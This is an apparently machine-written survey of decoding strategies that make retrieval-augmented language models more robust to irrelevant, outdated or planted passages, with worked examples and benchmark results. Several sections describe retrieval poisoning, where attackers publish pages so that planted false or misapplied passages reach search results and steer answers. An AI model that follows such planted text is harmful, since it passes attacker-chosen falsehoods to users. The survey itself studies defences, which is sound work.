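# Decoding strategies for robustness to noisy or misleading context in retrieval-augmented language models

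## How retrieved text shapes an answer and how it misleads

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model answers a question with those documents in its prompt. ChatGPT and Gemini work this way when they search the web. RAG is used because what a model learned in training has gaps and stops at a certain date, and fetched text can supply what is missing. But search engines also return text that is irrelevant, outdated or wrong, and sometimes text that somebody wrote to steer the answer, all of which enters the prompt with the same status as accurate text.

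Decoding turns a model's scores for possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) into text, one token at a time. Some methods alter decoding so that bad documents do less harm and good ones still help. These methods work only on the scores, so what they can achieve depends on how retrieved text changes those scores.

### From search result to next token

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) describes a simple pipeline. A script cuts 20,958 paragraphs into chunks of 80 to 140 tokens. An embedding model turns each chunk and the question into separate lists of 384 numbers, and the retriever returns the two to five chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. A packing step then places up to about 452 tokens of these chunks in a template with the question and an instruction to answer briefly from the context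 alone.

Only now does the language model come in. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Suppose a model is asked "What was California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015?", to which the right answer is 9 dollars, and its vocabulary has only two tokens, "9" and "10". In this example, which uses invented scores, the question alone gives logits of 2.2 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. Adding a passage with the false figure of 10 dollars changes the logits to 1.0 and 2.4, and the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.80. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the answer changes from "9" to "10". The system appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a stop token.

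Answering from the question alone is called closed-book answering. The example above contains two predictions. The no-context prediction $p_{mem}$ gives the next-token probabilities when the prompt holds only the question and the answer so far. The with-context prediction $p_{ctx}$ gives them when the prompt also holds the retrieved text. Nearly every method in this field compares the two. Context-aware decoding, for example, exaggerates the difference between them. The with-context prediction still draws on the model's memory as well as the passage, which is why "9" keeps a probability of 0.20 in the example.

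Two measurements recur. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two tokens. The closed-book prediction of 0.90 and 0.10 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the prediction with the false passage, 0.20 and 0.80, has 0.72 bits. Low entropy means that the model gives one token most of the probability, whether or not that token is right. A blunt false sentence in the retrieved text can produce very low entropy.

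The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two predictions differ. Average them, take the entropy of the average, and subtract the mean of their two entropies:

$$JSD(p,q) = H\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(p)+H(q)\right)$$

In the example, the averaged probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, so the JSD is 0.99 − 0.60, or about 0.40. If the passage had left "9" at 0.80, the JSD would have been about 0.01. With base-2 logarithms, the JSD lies between 0 (identical predictions) and 1 (no overlap). Swapping the two predictions doesn't change it, so it measures how much they disagree but not which one is right.

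### Kinds of bad passage

An irrelevant passage neither contains the correct answer nor supports a wrong one. A misleading passage supports a wrong answer because it is mistaken, outdated or deliberately deceptive. Here is the wage question with one passage of each kind.

| Kind | What the search step might fetch |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | "California employers must allow a 30-minute meal break in shifts longer than five hours." |
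| Misleading, because false | "On 1 January 2015, California's minimum wage was 10 dollars." |
| Misleading, though true | "On 1 January 2016, California's minimum wage was 10 dollars." |
| Misleading, because outdated | A page from early 2014: "California's minimum wage is 8 dollars." |
| Misleading, because planted | A fake wage guide with the 10-dollar figure, which somebody has published for search engines to find |

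Irrelevant and misleading passages are hard to tell apart in practice. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born, paired with a passage that states his eldest son's birth date. The passage doesn't strictly support a wrong answer, but it has a date next to the right surname. Other passages in their collection contain a wrong answer that is denied, hypothetical, or hedged with "may have". To measure how distracting a passage is, they instruct the model to answer from it or else output "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect is one minus the probability of that output.

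They also found that the irrelevant passages a retriever ranks highest are the most distracting, and that adding a re-ranker (a second model that re-sorts the results) makes the top ones even more distracting. This makes sense, since a wrong passage that a good ranker places highly has to look a lot like an answer, so better search alone will not solve the problem.

Retrieved text often misleads because it is outdated. In tests with search engine results, *HoH* (2025) found outdated documents more than half the time, and they harmed answers far more than merely distracting passages did.

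Some misleading passages are planted by attackers. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes a typical attacker who can publish web pages and get at least one of them into the results for the targeted questions. This attacker cannot change the ranking algorithm, edit Wikipedia or government sites, or see the system's instructions. Planted passages can mislead even when they are true. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted wholly factual documents that answered a neighbouring question, much like the 2016 wage above. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average over 12 pairings of model and benchmark, and by 17.3 points in the worst pairing. Fact-checking each passage would not have caught these documents, which is one reason some defences limit how much any small group of passages can influence the answer, whatever they contain.

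### Four combinations of memory and text

The model's memory and the retrieved text can each be right or wrong about a question, which gives four combinations. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) name three of them in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*.

| | Text right | Text wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Agreement | Resistance |
| **Memory wrong** | Correction | (both wrong) |

In correction, the system should follow the text, and in resistance it should rely on its memory. In agreement, it only has to preserve the answer that both sources support. A question's cell depends on the model, so Jiang and colleagues ask each model every question in three phrasings, without retrieved text. They count the model's memory as right if all three answers are right and as wrong if all three are wrong. They drop questions with mixed results.

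Suppose a decoder gives the text a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and memory the rest. The log-odds of the right token over a wrong one are then

$$(1-w)\,\ell_{mem} + w\,\ell_{ctx}$$

where each $\ell$ is the log of the right token's probability divided by the wrong token's. The wage example is a case of resistance, with $\ell_{mem} = 2.2$ and $\ell_{ctx} = -1.4$. The sum stays positive, and the answer stays "9", as long as the text gets less than 61% of the weight. In agreement both terms are positive and any weight will do. When memory and text favour the same wrong token, both terms are negative, and no average of two negative numbers is positive. Jiang and colleagues leave this combination out of their benchmark for that reason.

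Combining the two predictions can still produce the right answer by luck. If memory favours "8" and the text favours "10", a blend can rank the correct "9" above both, provided it was a close second in each. A decoder with $w > 1$ can also select the right token if the passage happens to make the wrong one slightly less likely. But nothing in the two predictions identifies the right token, so no rule for weighting them can reliably select it. The system must either get another passage or abstain.

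Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured both correction and resistance using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names. Each question came with a document that held the answer, and they made small or absurd changes to that answer. When only the document was right, GPT-4o followed it 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 90.1%. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o still followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. These 2024 models were good at correction but much worse at resistance. Testing both matters because a model that ignored every document would score perfectly on resistance alone.

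Two patterns in the data are useful for decoding. The models followed a wrong document less often the further its figure was from their closed-book answer, and less often when they had given that answer a high probability. A decoder can read this probability at every step.

### Two meanings of "robust"

A tenant who asks how much notice her lease requires wants the figure in the lease, even if the model has memorized a more common one. A patient who asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug wants the true dose, even if the top search result is wrong. The tenant needs faithfulness to the supplied text, while the patient needs factual accuracy. One answer can satisfy both needs when the text is correct, but when it is wrong, they require conflicting answers from the same model and prompt, and only the user's purpose determines which is right. Papers in this field call both "robustness", which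 causes much confusion.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a fall in GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% when the model is shown a plausible contradicting passage. The figures come from *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), which measured something narrower than "accuracy" suggests. Sun, Bai and Dredze first established which answer the model gave consistently without a passage. They then showed it a passage, told it to rely on its own knowledge, and had it explain itself and choose among four options. They counted a response as correct if it matched the earlier answer. GPT-5.2 kept its answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible, like a claim that a dance party carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos.

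The plausible contradictions came from datasets in which a question has two or more acceptable answers, so a model that switched answers was not necessarily wrong. The experiment shows that GPT-5.2 could not keep a plausible passage out of its answer when asked to. It also had trouble when told to use only the passage, losing about 31 points when the passage was an implausible contradiction.

Jeripity Venkata's experiments show how much the prompt's instructions affect whether a model repeats false context. He put a single false sentence, such as the wrong director for a film, in front of each of 450 questions. GPT-5.5 repeated the falsehood 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%. Part of this deference is harmless, since the models could answer only 62% and 52% of the questions closed-book, but the rates were just as high for the best-known facts. On a subset of 100 questions, he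 warned the models that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge, and the rates dropped to 6.1% and 7.6%. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, still followed the false sentence 50.6% of the time, and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

These results are hard to reconcile with those for GPT-5.2. The most likely reason is that a single invented sentence is easier to ignore than a real passage with a defensible answer, but the models and the wording of the instructions also differ. Whatever the reason, the near-total deference of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the text looks more like a default than an inability to do otherwise. A decoder that always strengthens the text's influence will raise faithfulness scores but lower accuracy scores wherever the text is wrong.

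### How much accuracy bad passages cost

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random documents and look-alike passages, which a language model wrote to resemble each question without helping to answer it. On MultihopRAG, whose questions require several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0 with no added noise, 81.0 with a random document and 33.0 with a look-alike. On Musique, a similar dataset, it scored 87.3, 85.0 and 37.4. The effect varied by dataset and model. On a third dataset, SealQA, look-alikes lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by less than two points. On MultihopRAG, random documents lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 70.0 to 41.0, while look-alikes lowered it only to 63.3.

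Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compare false passages with true but misapplied ones in *MisleadQA*. Each of their 959 multiple-choice questions, many of them about state minimum wages, has two passages that support the same wrong option. One is false, and the other is true of a different year, place or person. They tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only the questions that each model answered correctly without a passage. Shown alone, the false passage moved the models to the wrong option 75.4% of the time, and the misapplied one did so 29.3% of the time. OLMo-2-13B raises the second figure, which averages 20.6% across the other five models.

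Adding a correct passage reduced wrong switches to 0.9% for the misapplied fact, but the answer still followed the false passage 21.0% of the time. This rate depended heavily on order, at 3.9% when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false one did.

Earlier work had found a milder pattern, "lost in the middle", in which models use the start and end of a long prompt better than its centre. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, reproduced it by moving one good passage through five positions among weak distractors. With Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy was 80.8% in the first position, 79.0% in the second and 82.7% in the last. Replacing one weak distractor with a strong one lowered accuracy by about 6 points. With real search results, however, deliberate orderings did no better than random shuffling. More than 60% of questions had a strong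 distractor among the top ten results, and any ordering that favours the good passages also favours the strong distractors.

The large order effect in *MisleadQA* does not contradict this, because its prompts contained only two passages, which flatly disagreed. In both experiments, the position nearest the question had the most influence. Wang and colleagues put the question first and Cuconasu and colleagues put it last, so closeness to the question may matter more than being first or last, though neither experiment isolates its effect.

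Retrieving more passages can make answers less accurate, even when the right paragraph is found more often. When Muthyam increased the number of passages from two to five, the share of questions for which the right paragraph was retrieved rose from 72.6% to 83.4%. Exact match, the share of answers that equal an accepted answer word for word after light normalization, rose from 45.5% at two passages to 48.1% at three, then fell to 36.7% at five. The model was FLAN-T5-base, which is small and old and has a 512-token limit, so truncated prompts may account for some of the fall.

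Misleading text also causes much newer models to fail. *DRNoise* (2026) gave search agents (models that issue their own queries in a loop) 100 questions whose answers they had to piece together from records. One question asked which supplier held a current safety certificate and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The records led to Brindle Components. The researchers then added a trade review to the searchable collection that named Orison Fabrication instead. Adding one such document per question cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%. GPT-5.4 also searched less, averaging 4.5 searches per question instead of 7.1.

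When the researchers skipped the search and put all the records in the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered all 100 questions correctly without the false document and 91 with it. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore arises while the agent decides what to look up and when to stop. A decoder that reweighs passages already in the prompt might recover those nine answers but would do little about the rest.

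## Contrasting predictions with and without the retrieved text

Contrastive decoding chooses tokens by the difference between two predictions. With retrieved text, the decoder compares the prediction made with the text, $p_{ctx}$, to the prediction made without it, $p_{mem}$, and favours tokens that the text makes more likely. This stops a model from ignoring correct documents, but it does harm when the documents are wrong.

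### From two models to one

The technique began with two models and no documents. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves or drifting off topic when they continue a story or an article. Small models have these faults more often than large ones, so they scored each token by the gap between a large model and a small one:

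$$\log p_{large}(y) - \log p_{small}(y)$$

In one example, the large model tended to repeat "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. Subtracting the small model's scores favoured "1961".

Used alone, the gap also gives high scores to absurd tokens. In the same example, the large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the small model gave it a probability about 37,500 times lower, so this token scored highest of all. Obvious tokens, meanwhile, get very low scores. The tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the gap is close to zero. Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility filter, which discards every token with less than a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token. The filter removes "NetMessage", and after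 "unic" it leaves only "orn".

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, replaced the two models with one model and two prompts. Their method, context-aware decoding (CAD), starts from the with-context prediction and multiplies each token's probability by a power of the ratio between the two predictions:

$$q(y) \propto p_{ctx}(y)\left(\frac{p_{ctx}(y)}{p_{mem}(y)}\right)^{\alpha} = p_{ctx}(y)^{1+\alpha}\,p_{mem}(y)^{-\alpha}$$

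The sign ∝ means that the decoder then rescales the results to add up to 1. The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information between the text and the token, which is positive if the text made the token more likely and negative if it made the token less likely. The contrast strength α sets how much this counts, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of logits, the formula becomes

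$$q = \text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,z_{ctx} - \alpha\,z_{mem}\right]$$

Image generators use a formula of the same form, called classifier-free guidance, to make a picture follow its prompt. For text, the model has to run twice for every token, once with the retrieved documents and once without.

If a passage doesn't change any token's probability, the ratio is 1 for every token and CAD has no effect. But an irrelevant passage usually shifts some probabilities a little, and CAD enlarges those shifts along with the useful ones.

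### The original experiments

Shi and colleagues gave LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many times Argentina had won. It answered "Two", which matched its outdated training data rather than the document.

CAD was tested on eight models of roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters, with α = 0.5 for news summaries and α = 1 for tasks where the text conflicts with what the model memorized. In one of these tasks, MemoTrap, the model must give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending, such as "Better late than" followed by "early". NQ-Swap uses questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages, and replaces the right answer in each passage with a random name of the same type. The model is scored as correct if it answers with the replacement.

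| Test | LLaMA-30B, ordinary | LLaMA-30B, CAD | FLAN-T5 11B, ordinary | FLAN-T5 11B, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DM summaries, factual consistency | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| XSum summaries, factual consistency | 47.7 | 66.4 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| MemoTrap, exact match | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| NQ, exact match | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| NQ-Swap, exact match | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

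The consistency scores come from FactKB, an automatic measure of whether a summary agrees with its article. CAD improved every model on every test except the two FLAN-T5 models on NQ, because NQ had been part of their training. Among OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the gain on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap grew with model size, perhaps because larger models have more memorized answers to rely on.

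CAD helped LLaMA, which was not instruction-tuned, much more than it helped the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5. With ordinary decoding, FLAN-T5 already scored 73.0 on NQ-Swap, nearly twice LLaMA's score with CAD. FLAN-T5's training on NQ explains some of that gap, but CAD was mostly correcting a weakness that is much smaller in instruction-tuned models.

NQ-Swap measures faithfulness to the text, not factual accuracy. Every altered passage is false, so a higher score means the model repeats more falsehoods. Shi and colleagues recommend context-aware decoding (CAD) for overriding the model's memory with "reliable and trusted information", but search results often don't meet that condition.

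Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, repeated the comparison on six newer instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. CAD raised the average score on altered passages from 60.3 to 68.1 and lowered it on ordinary passages from 74.7 to 72.6. In one success, the model gave 1922 as the year Ireland gained its independence, the altered passage gave 1971, and CAD changed the answer to 1971. One failure involved a question about the longest winning streak of the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team. The passage mentioned the team's "two longest winning streaks" and gave the longest as 111 games. Ordinary sampling produced "111", and CAD changed it to "two".

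### Mixing the predictions or pushing past the text

Jiang and colleagues place memory, ordinary decoding and CAD on a single scale:

$$q_\tau(y) \propto p_{mem}(y)^{1-\tau}\,p_{ctx}(y)^{\tau}$$

At τ = 0 the decoder uses memory alone, and at τ = 1 it uses the ordinary with-context prediction. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the with-context prediction, away from memory. CAD sets τ = 1 + α, so it always extrapolates.

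Jiang and colleagues prove that each range solves an optimization problem. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $KL(q\|p)$ measures how far a prediction $q$ departs from another prediction $p$. For τ between 0 and 1, $q_\tau$ is the prediction closest to memory among all those within a set distance of the with-context prediction. For τ above 1, it minimizes

$$KL(q\|p_{ctx}) - \eta\,KL(q\|p_{mem}), \qquad \eta = 1 - \frac{1}{\tau}$$

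The second term rewards distance from memory, whether memory is right or wrong. For CAD with α = 1, η is one half, so the reward for each unit of distance from memory is half the penalty for each unit of distance from the with-context prediction.

To see when an answer changes, compare two tokens, $a$ and $b$. The log-odds of $a$ over $b$ are the weighted sum from the minimum-wage example, with τ as a weight that may now exceed 1:

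$$\ell(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,\ell_{mem} + \tau\,\ell_{ctx}$$

This is a straight line in τ, so unless it is flat it crosses zero exactly once, at

$$\tau^* = \frac{\ell_{mem}}{\ell_{mem} - \ell_{ctx}}$$

The preferred token flips at this threshold.

Suppose somebody asks for the capital of France and the retrieved passage says Lyon. To keep the arithmetic simple, let memory give Paris 0.8 and Lyon 0.2, and let the prediction with the passage be 0.3 and 0.7. The log-odds of Paris over Lyon are then

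$$\ell_{mem} = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39, \qquad \ell_{ctx} = \ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} = -0.85$$

and the flip comes at $\tau^* = 1.39 / (1.39 + 0.85)$, or about 0.62. For CAD with α = 1, Paris gets a weight of $0.3^2/0.8 = 0.11$ and Lyon gets $0.7^2/0.2 = 2.45$. Rescaled, Paris has a probability of about 0.04.

| τ | Decoder | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Memory alone | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Even mixture | 0.57 | 0.43 |
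| 0.62 | Flip threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Ordinary decoding with the passage | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | CAD, α = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 2 | CAD, α = 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

This is a case of resistance. Ordinary decoding already gives the wrong answer, and CAD makes that answer nearly certain. When Jiang and colleagues asked four models this question, all four answered "Paris" from memory and "Lyon" when given the passage, with both ordinary decoding and CAD.

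The same numbers can apply to a question about the capital of Australia. Suppose the model's memory gives Sydney 0.8 and Canberra 0.2, and a correct passage changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. CAD strengthens this correction, raising Canberra from 0.70 to 0.96. If the system samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, wrong answers fall from 30% to 4%. The calculation is identical to the one for Lyon because the formula has no term for which source is right.

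Under greedy decoding, however, CAD has no effect on the Australian answer, since Canberra already leads at τ = 1. CAD with α = 1 can switch a greedy answer only if the flip threshold lies between 1 and 2. The World Cup question is an example. Suppose memory gives "Two" 0.9 and "Three" 0.1, and the document moves them to 0.6 and 0.4. "Two" still leads, but the threshold is about 1.23, and at τ = 2 "Three" wins with a probability of 0.80. CAD therefore helps under greedy decoding only when the text moved the prediction the right way but not far enough. Those cases become rarer as models follow their documents more readily, and the newer models tested with a single false sentence repeated it almost every time.

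A threshold between 1 and 2 can also produce a wrong answer when memory and the text agree on the right one. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The passage named Michael Gambon, and the model answered correctly both with and without it, but CAD answered "Richard Harris", the actor who had died. This can happen whenever the passage supports the right answer less strongly than memory does. Suppose the model gives Gambon a probability of 0.95 and Harris 0.05 from memory, but 0.70 and 0.30 with the passage. Because Gambon's probability is lower with the passage, CAD with α = 1 reduces it further, to 0.22.

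CAD can choose an answer that neither prediction favoured. In another of Tao and Agrawal's examples, about who voiced a Tyrannosaurus in *The Good Dinosaur*, the model answered Arlen Ness without the passage and Sam Elliott, which is correct, with it. CAD produced Woody Harrelson. A token with a very low initial probability can beat a well-supported one if its probability rises by a large enough proportion. At α = 1, a token that rises from 0.02 to 0.20 when the passage is added gets a CAD weight of 2.0, while one that rises from 0.30 to 0.60 gets only 1.2.

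The losses that Lee and colleagues measured on ordinary passages follow the same pattern. When the passage contained the model's initial answer, CAD hurt performance more if the model had assigned that answer a higher probability without the passage.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how raising τ affects whole answers. The exact-match scores below are for the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has no instruction tuning, on TriState-Bench, their benchmark for correction, resistance and agreement.

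| τ | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 |
| 0.5 | 40.8 | 42.5 | 89.3 |
| 0.75 | 70.5 | 17.8 | 81.8 |
| 1 (ordinary) | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| 1.5 (CAD, α = 0.5) | 33.0 | 1.0 | 30.5 |
| 2 (CAD, α = 1) | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |

Between 0 and 1, the table shows that as more questions pass their flip thresholds, CAD corrects answers the model had remembered wrongly but loses some it had remembered correctly, as expected. Ordinary decoding already loses nearly all the resistance cases, partly because the prompt told the model to use only the supplied references, so CAD can lose few more.

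The flip threshold does not explain the sharp drop in correction scores, because pushing towards a correct text should help. The drop occurs in the other three base models as well as Llama 3 8B. Ordinary decoding scored between 86 and 92 on correction in those three, and CAD with α = 1 scored about 20 points lower in two of them and 64 points lower in Qwen2.5 7B. The retrieved text still supports the right answer in these cases, but the decoder often fails to generate it correctly.

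### Running on, stopping early and degenerate text

CAD affects an answer's length as well as its content, because the stop token shares a probability distribution with ordinary tokens. The log-odds formula applies here with the next word as $a$ and the stop token as $b$. A τ above 1 exaggerates the passage's effect on the odds of continuing rather than stopping. The answer may therefore run on if the passage raises those odds relative to memory, or end too soon if it lowers them.

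Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 2 it went on to copy a sentence from the passage estimating how many pyramids Sudan has. To illustrate why, without the passage the model might give stopping after "Sudan" a probability of 0.8 and continuing 0.2. The passage contains a sentence that continues after that word, so with it the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.4. Ordinary greedy decoding would still stop, but CAD with α = 1 raises the probability of continuing to 0.64, so the answer gets longer.

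Qwen2.5 7B stopped early, and at τ = 2 it shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander" and "Sargasso Sea" to "Sargasso". Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the high probability of stop tokens in Qwen's memory. But their formula puts a negative exponent on the memory probability, so a high value should make stopping less likely. The "unicorn" problem is a more likely explanation. After "Greenland", the word "shark" may be so predictable from the question that the passage cannot make it any more likely. If the probabilities from memory are 0.998 for "shark" and 0.002 for stopping, and the passage changes them to 0.95 and 0.05, the stop token becomes 25 times more likely. CAD with α = 1 then gives it a probability of 0.58, and the answer ends after one word.

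Mistral 7B produced degenerate text, including rows of underscores, the bare word "Instructions:" and a copyright line from a tutoring website. The cause is small denominators. A token with almost no probability in the prediction without the retrieved text can have an enormous ratio, as "NetMessage" did in Li and colleagues' example. With that token's two probabilities, the CAD formula gives a weight of about 0.0001 at α = 1, but 4.2 at α = 2. A sensible token with a probability of 0.5 in both predictions keeps a weight of 0.5 at any α. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and a single one with an extreme ratio can ruin the answer.

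Exact match somewhat overstates the damage, because the long answer about Sudan scores zero even though it names the right country. But "Alexander" for Alexander Fleming and the row of underscores are real failures. Instruction tuning does not remove the problem. In the agreement setting, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 89.8 with ordinary decoding and 53.3 with CAD at α = 1.

Li and colleagues' plausibility filter, which the CAD formula lacks, would remove "NetMessage". In the shark example, it would also remove the stop token, whose probability of 0.05 is less than a tenth of the top token's 0.95. It would not shorten the answer about Sudan, where both options are plausible, or bring back Paris.

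A weaker contrast avoids most of the damage but also has less effect. At α = 0.25, CAD on Llama 2 13B stayed within two points of ordinary decoding in correction, resistance and agreement, and did not beat it in any of them. Later methods adjust α at each step because no fixed strength suits every token.

### Contrast against an irrelevant passage

CAD compares a prompt that contains a passage with one that does not, so the difference includes the effect of having any passage there at all. Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, add a third prompt with a deliberately irrelevant passage. Writing $p_{rel}$ for the prediction with the retrieved passage and $p_{irr}$ for the prediction with the irrelevant one, their formula is

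$$q(y) \propto p_{mem}(y)\left(\frac{p_{rel}(y)}{p_{irr}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent on $p_{mem}$ is now positive, so the decoder no longer penalizes a token for being likely from memory. They found α = 1 to be the best fixed strength. At that setting, the method differs from ordinary decoding only to the extent that an irrelevant passage changes the model's prediction. If the passage changes nothing, $p_{irr}$ equals $p_{mem}$ and the two cancel, which leaves ordinary decoding.

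In the Paris example, suppose an irrelevant passage lowers the probability of Paris from 0.8 to 0.7. The formula corrects for this drop and gives Paris 0.42, compared with 0.30 under ordinary decoding and 0.04 under CAD. If the irrelevant passage instead raises Paris to 0.9, the formula gives it 0.16. Lyon is still more probable than Paris in both cases, but by a smaller margin than under CAD.

The irrelevant passage must not contain the answer. Low-ranked search results are risky because useful information can appear anywhere in the top 100. Zhao and colleagues instead use the passage whose embedding is furthest from that of the retrieved one. With Llama 2 70B, this choice scored 58.9 on NQ, compared with 56.7 for a random passage and 58.0 for a fixed, handwritten passage with no useful content. The differences were smaller on two other datasets, so the fixed passage is a reasonable substitute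 when calculating distances takes too much compute.

The gains over ordinary decoding were modest. With Llama 2 70B and α = 1, exact match rose from 56.1 to 58.9 on NQ and from 76.1 to 78.4 on TriviaQA. Both datasets supplied passages known to be relevant. On PopQA, where the passage was the top search result, the score went from 42.7 to 42.6. A version that sets α from the model's confidence reached 44.3 on PopQA but fell below ordinary decoding on NQ. Zhao and colleagues summarize their results using whichever version did better on each dataset. Their own implementation of CAD, with α = 0.5, scored below ordinary decoding on all three datasets, one of many conflicting results on CAD across papers. Running three prompts made decoding about three times slower.

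Lee and colleagues tested a simpler variant on their six newer models. They kept the CAD formula but replaced the no-context prediction with one made from another question's passage. This scored 66.1 on altered passages and 74.4 on ordinary ones, compared with 68.1 and 72.6 for CAD and 60.3 and 74.7 for ordinary sampling. The variant therefore kept most of CAD's gain on altered passages while avoiding most of its loss on ordinary ones. Because it had to process a second full passage, it used twice as many tokens as sampling, compared with 1.18 times as many for CAD.

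Both variants still treat the retrieved passage as the relevant one. If an attacker's page is the top search result, its false answer enters the formula through $p_{rel}$, and the contrast with an irrelevant passage strengthens the model's preference for that answer.

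## Setting the contrast strength from the model's uncertainty

Four methods from 2024 and 2025 recompute the contrast strength at every token. They use only the model's predictions with and without the context, so they need no training and no information about where a passage came from. The methods are easiest to compare by τ, the weight on the with-context prediction, which is 1 in ordinary decoding and higher in context-aware decoding (CAD).

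### ACD: comparing two entropies

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, designed adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD) for search results that may be useless. They compare the entropy of the prediction without the passage, $H_{mem}$, to the entropy with it, $H_{ctx}$:

$$\alpha = \frac{H_{mem}}{H_{mem} + H_{ctx}}, \qquad q(y) \propto p_{mem}(y)^{1-\alpha}\,p_{ctx}(y)^{\alpha}$$

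In ACD, τ equals α, whereas in CAD it equals 1 + α. Since ACD's α lies between 0 and 1, the method always mixes the predictions made with and without the retrieved text, and never extrapolates beyond the prediction made with it.

Suppose the model doesn't know an answer and its closed-book prediction has an entropy of 5 bits. A passage that states the answer might cut this to 0.5 bits, which gives the passage a weight of 5/5.5, or 0.91. If the model does know the answer, the closed-book entropy might be 0.5 bits, and an irrelevant passage might raise it to 1.5 bits. That passage then gets a weight of 0.5/2, or 0.25.

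Kim and colleagues tested four base models on three question sets, giving each model the top-ranked Wikipedia passage for each question. They split the questions by whether that passage was "gold" (the right one for the question) or noisy. The table gives exact-match scores for Llama 2 7B. MICD is Zhao and colleagues' method of contrasting with an irrelevant passage, in the version that sets its own weight.

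| Decoder | TriviaQA, gold | TriviaQA, noisy | NQ, gold | NQ, noisy | PopQA, gold | PopQA, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.4 | 33.5 | 61.3 | 12.4 | 81.2 | 7.8 |
| CAD | 73.7 | 24.8 | 51.6 | 9.1 | 72.2 | 6.0 |
| MICD | 86.0 | 40.8 | 52.2 | 16.5 | 77.4 | 11.4 |
| ACD | 88.0 | 42.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 82.8 | 11.5 |

On noisy passages, ACD scored between 4 and 9 points higher than greedy decoding, while CAD scored lower than greedy decoding on all three datasets. Across all the TriviaQA questions, greedy decoding scored 59.0 without the passage and 60.2 with it, so retrieval added only 1.2 points. ACD raised the score to 64.9. Kim and colleagues also tried a range of fixed weights between 0 and 1, and none did as well as ACD.

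The drawback is lower scores on gold passages from Natural Questions (NQ), where ACD fell from 61.3 to 56.6 with one model and by 1.1 to 2.5 points with the other three. ACD always gives some weight to the model's memory, so a wrong memory can override a correct passage.

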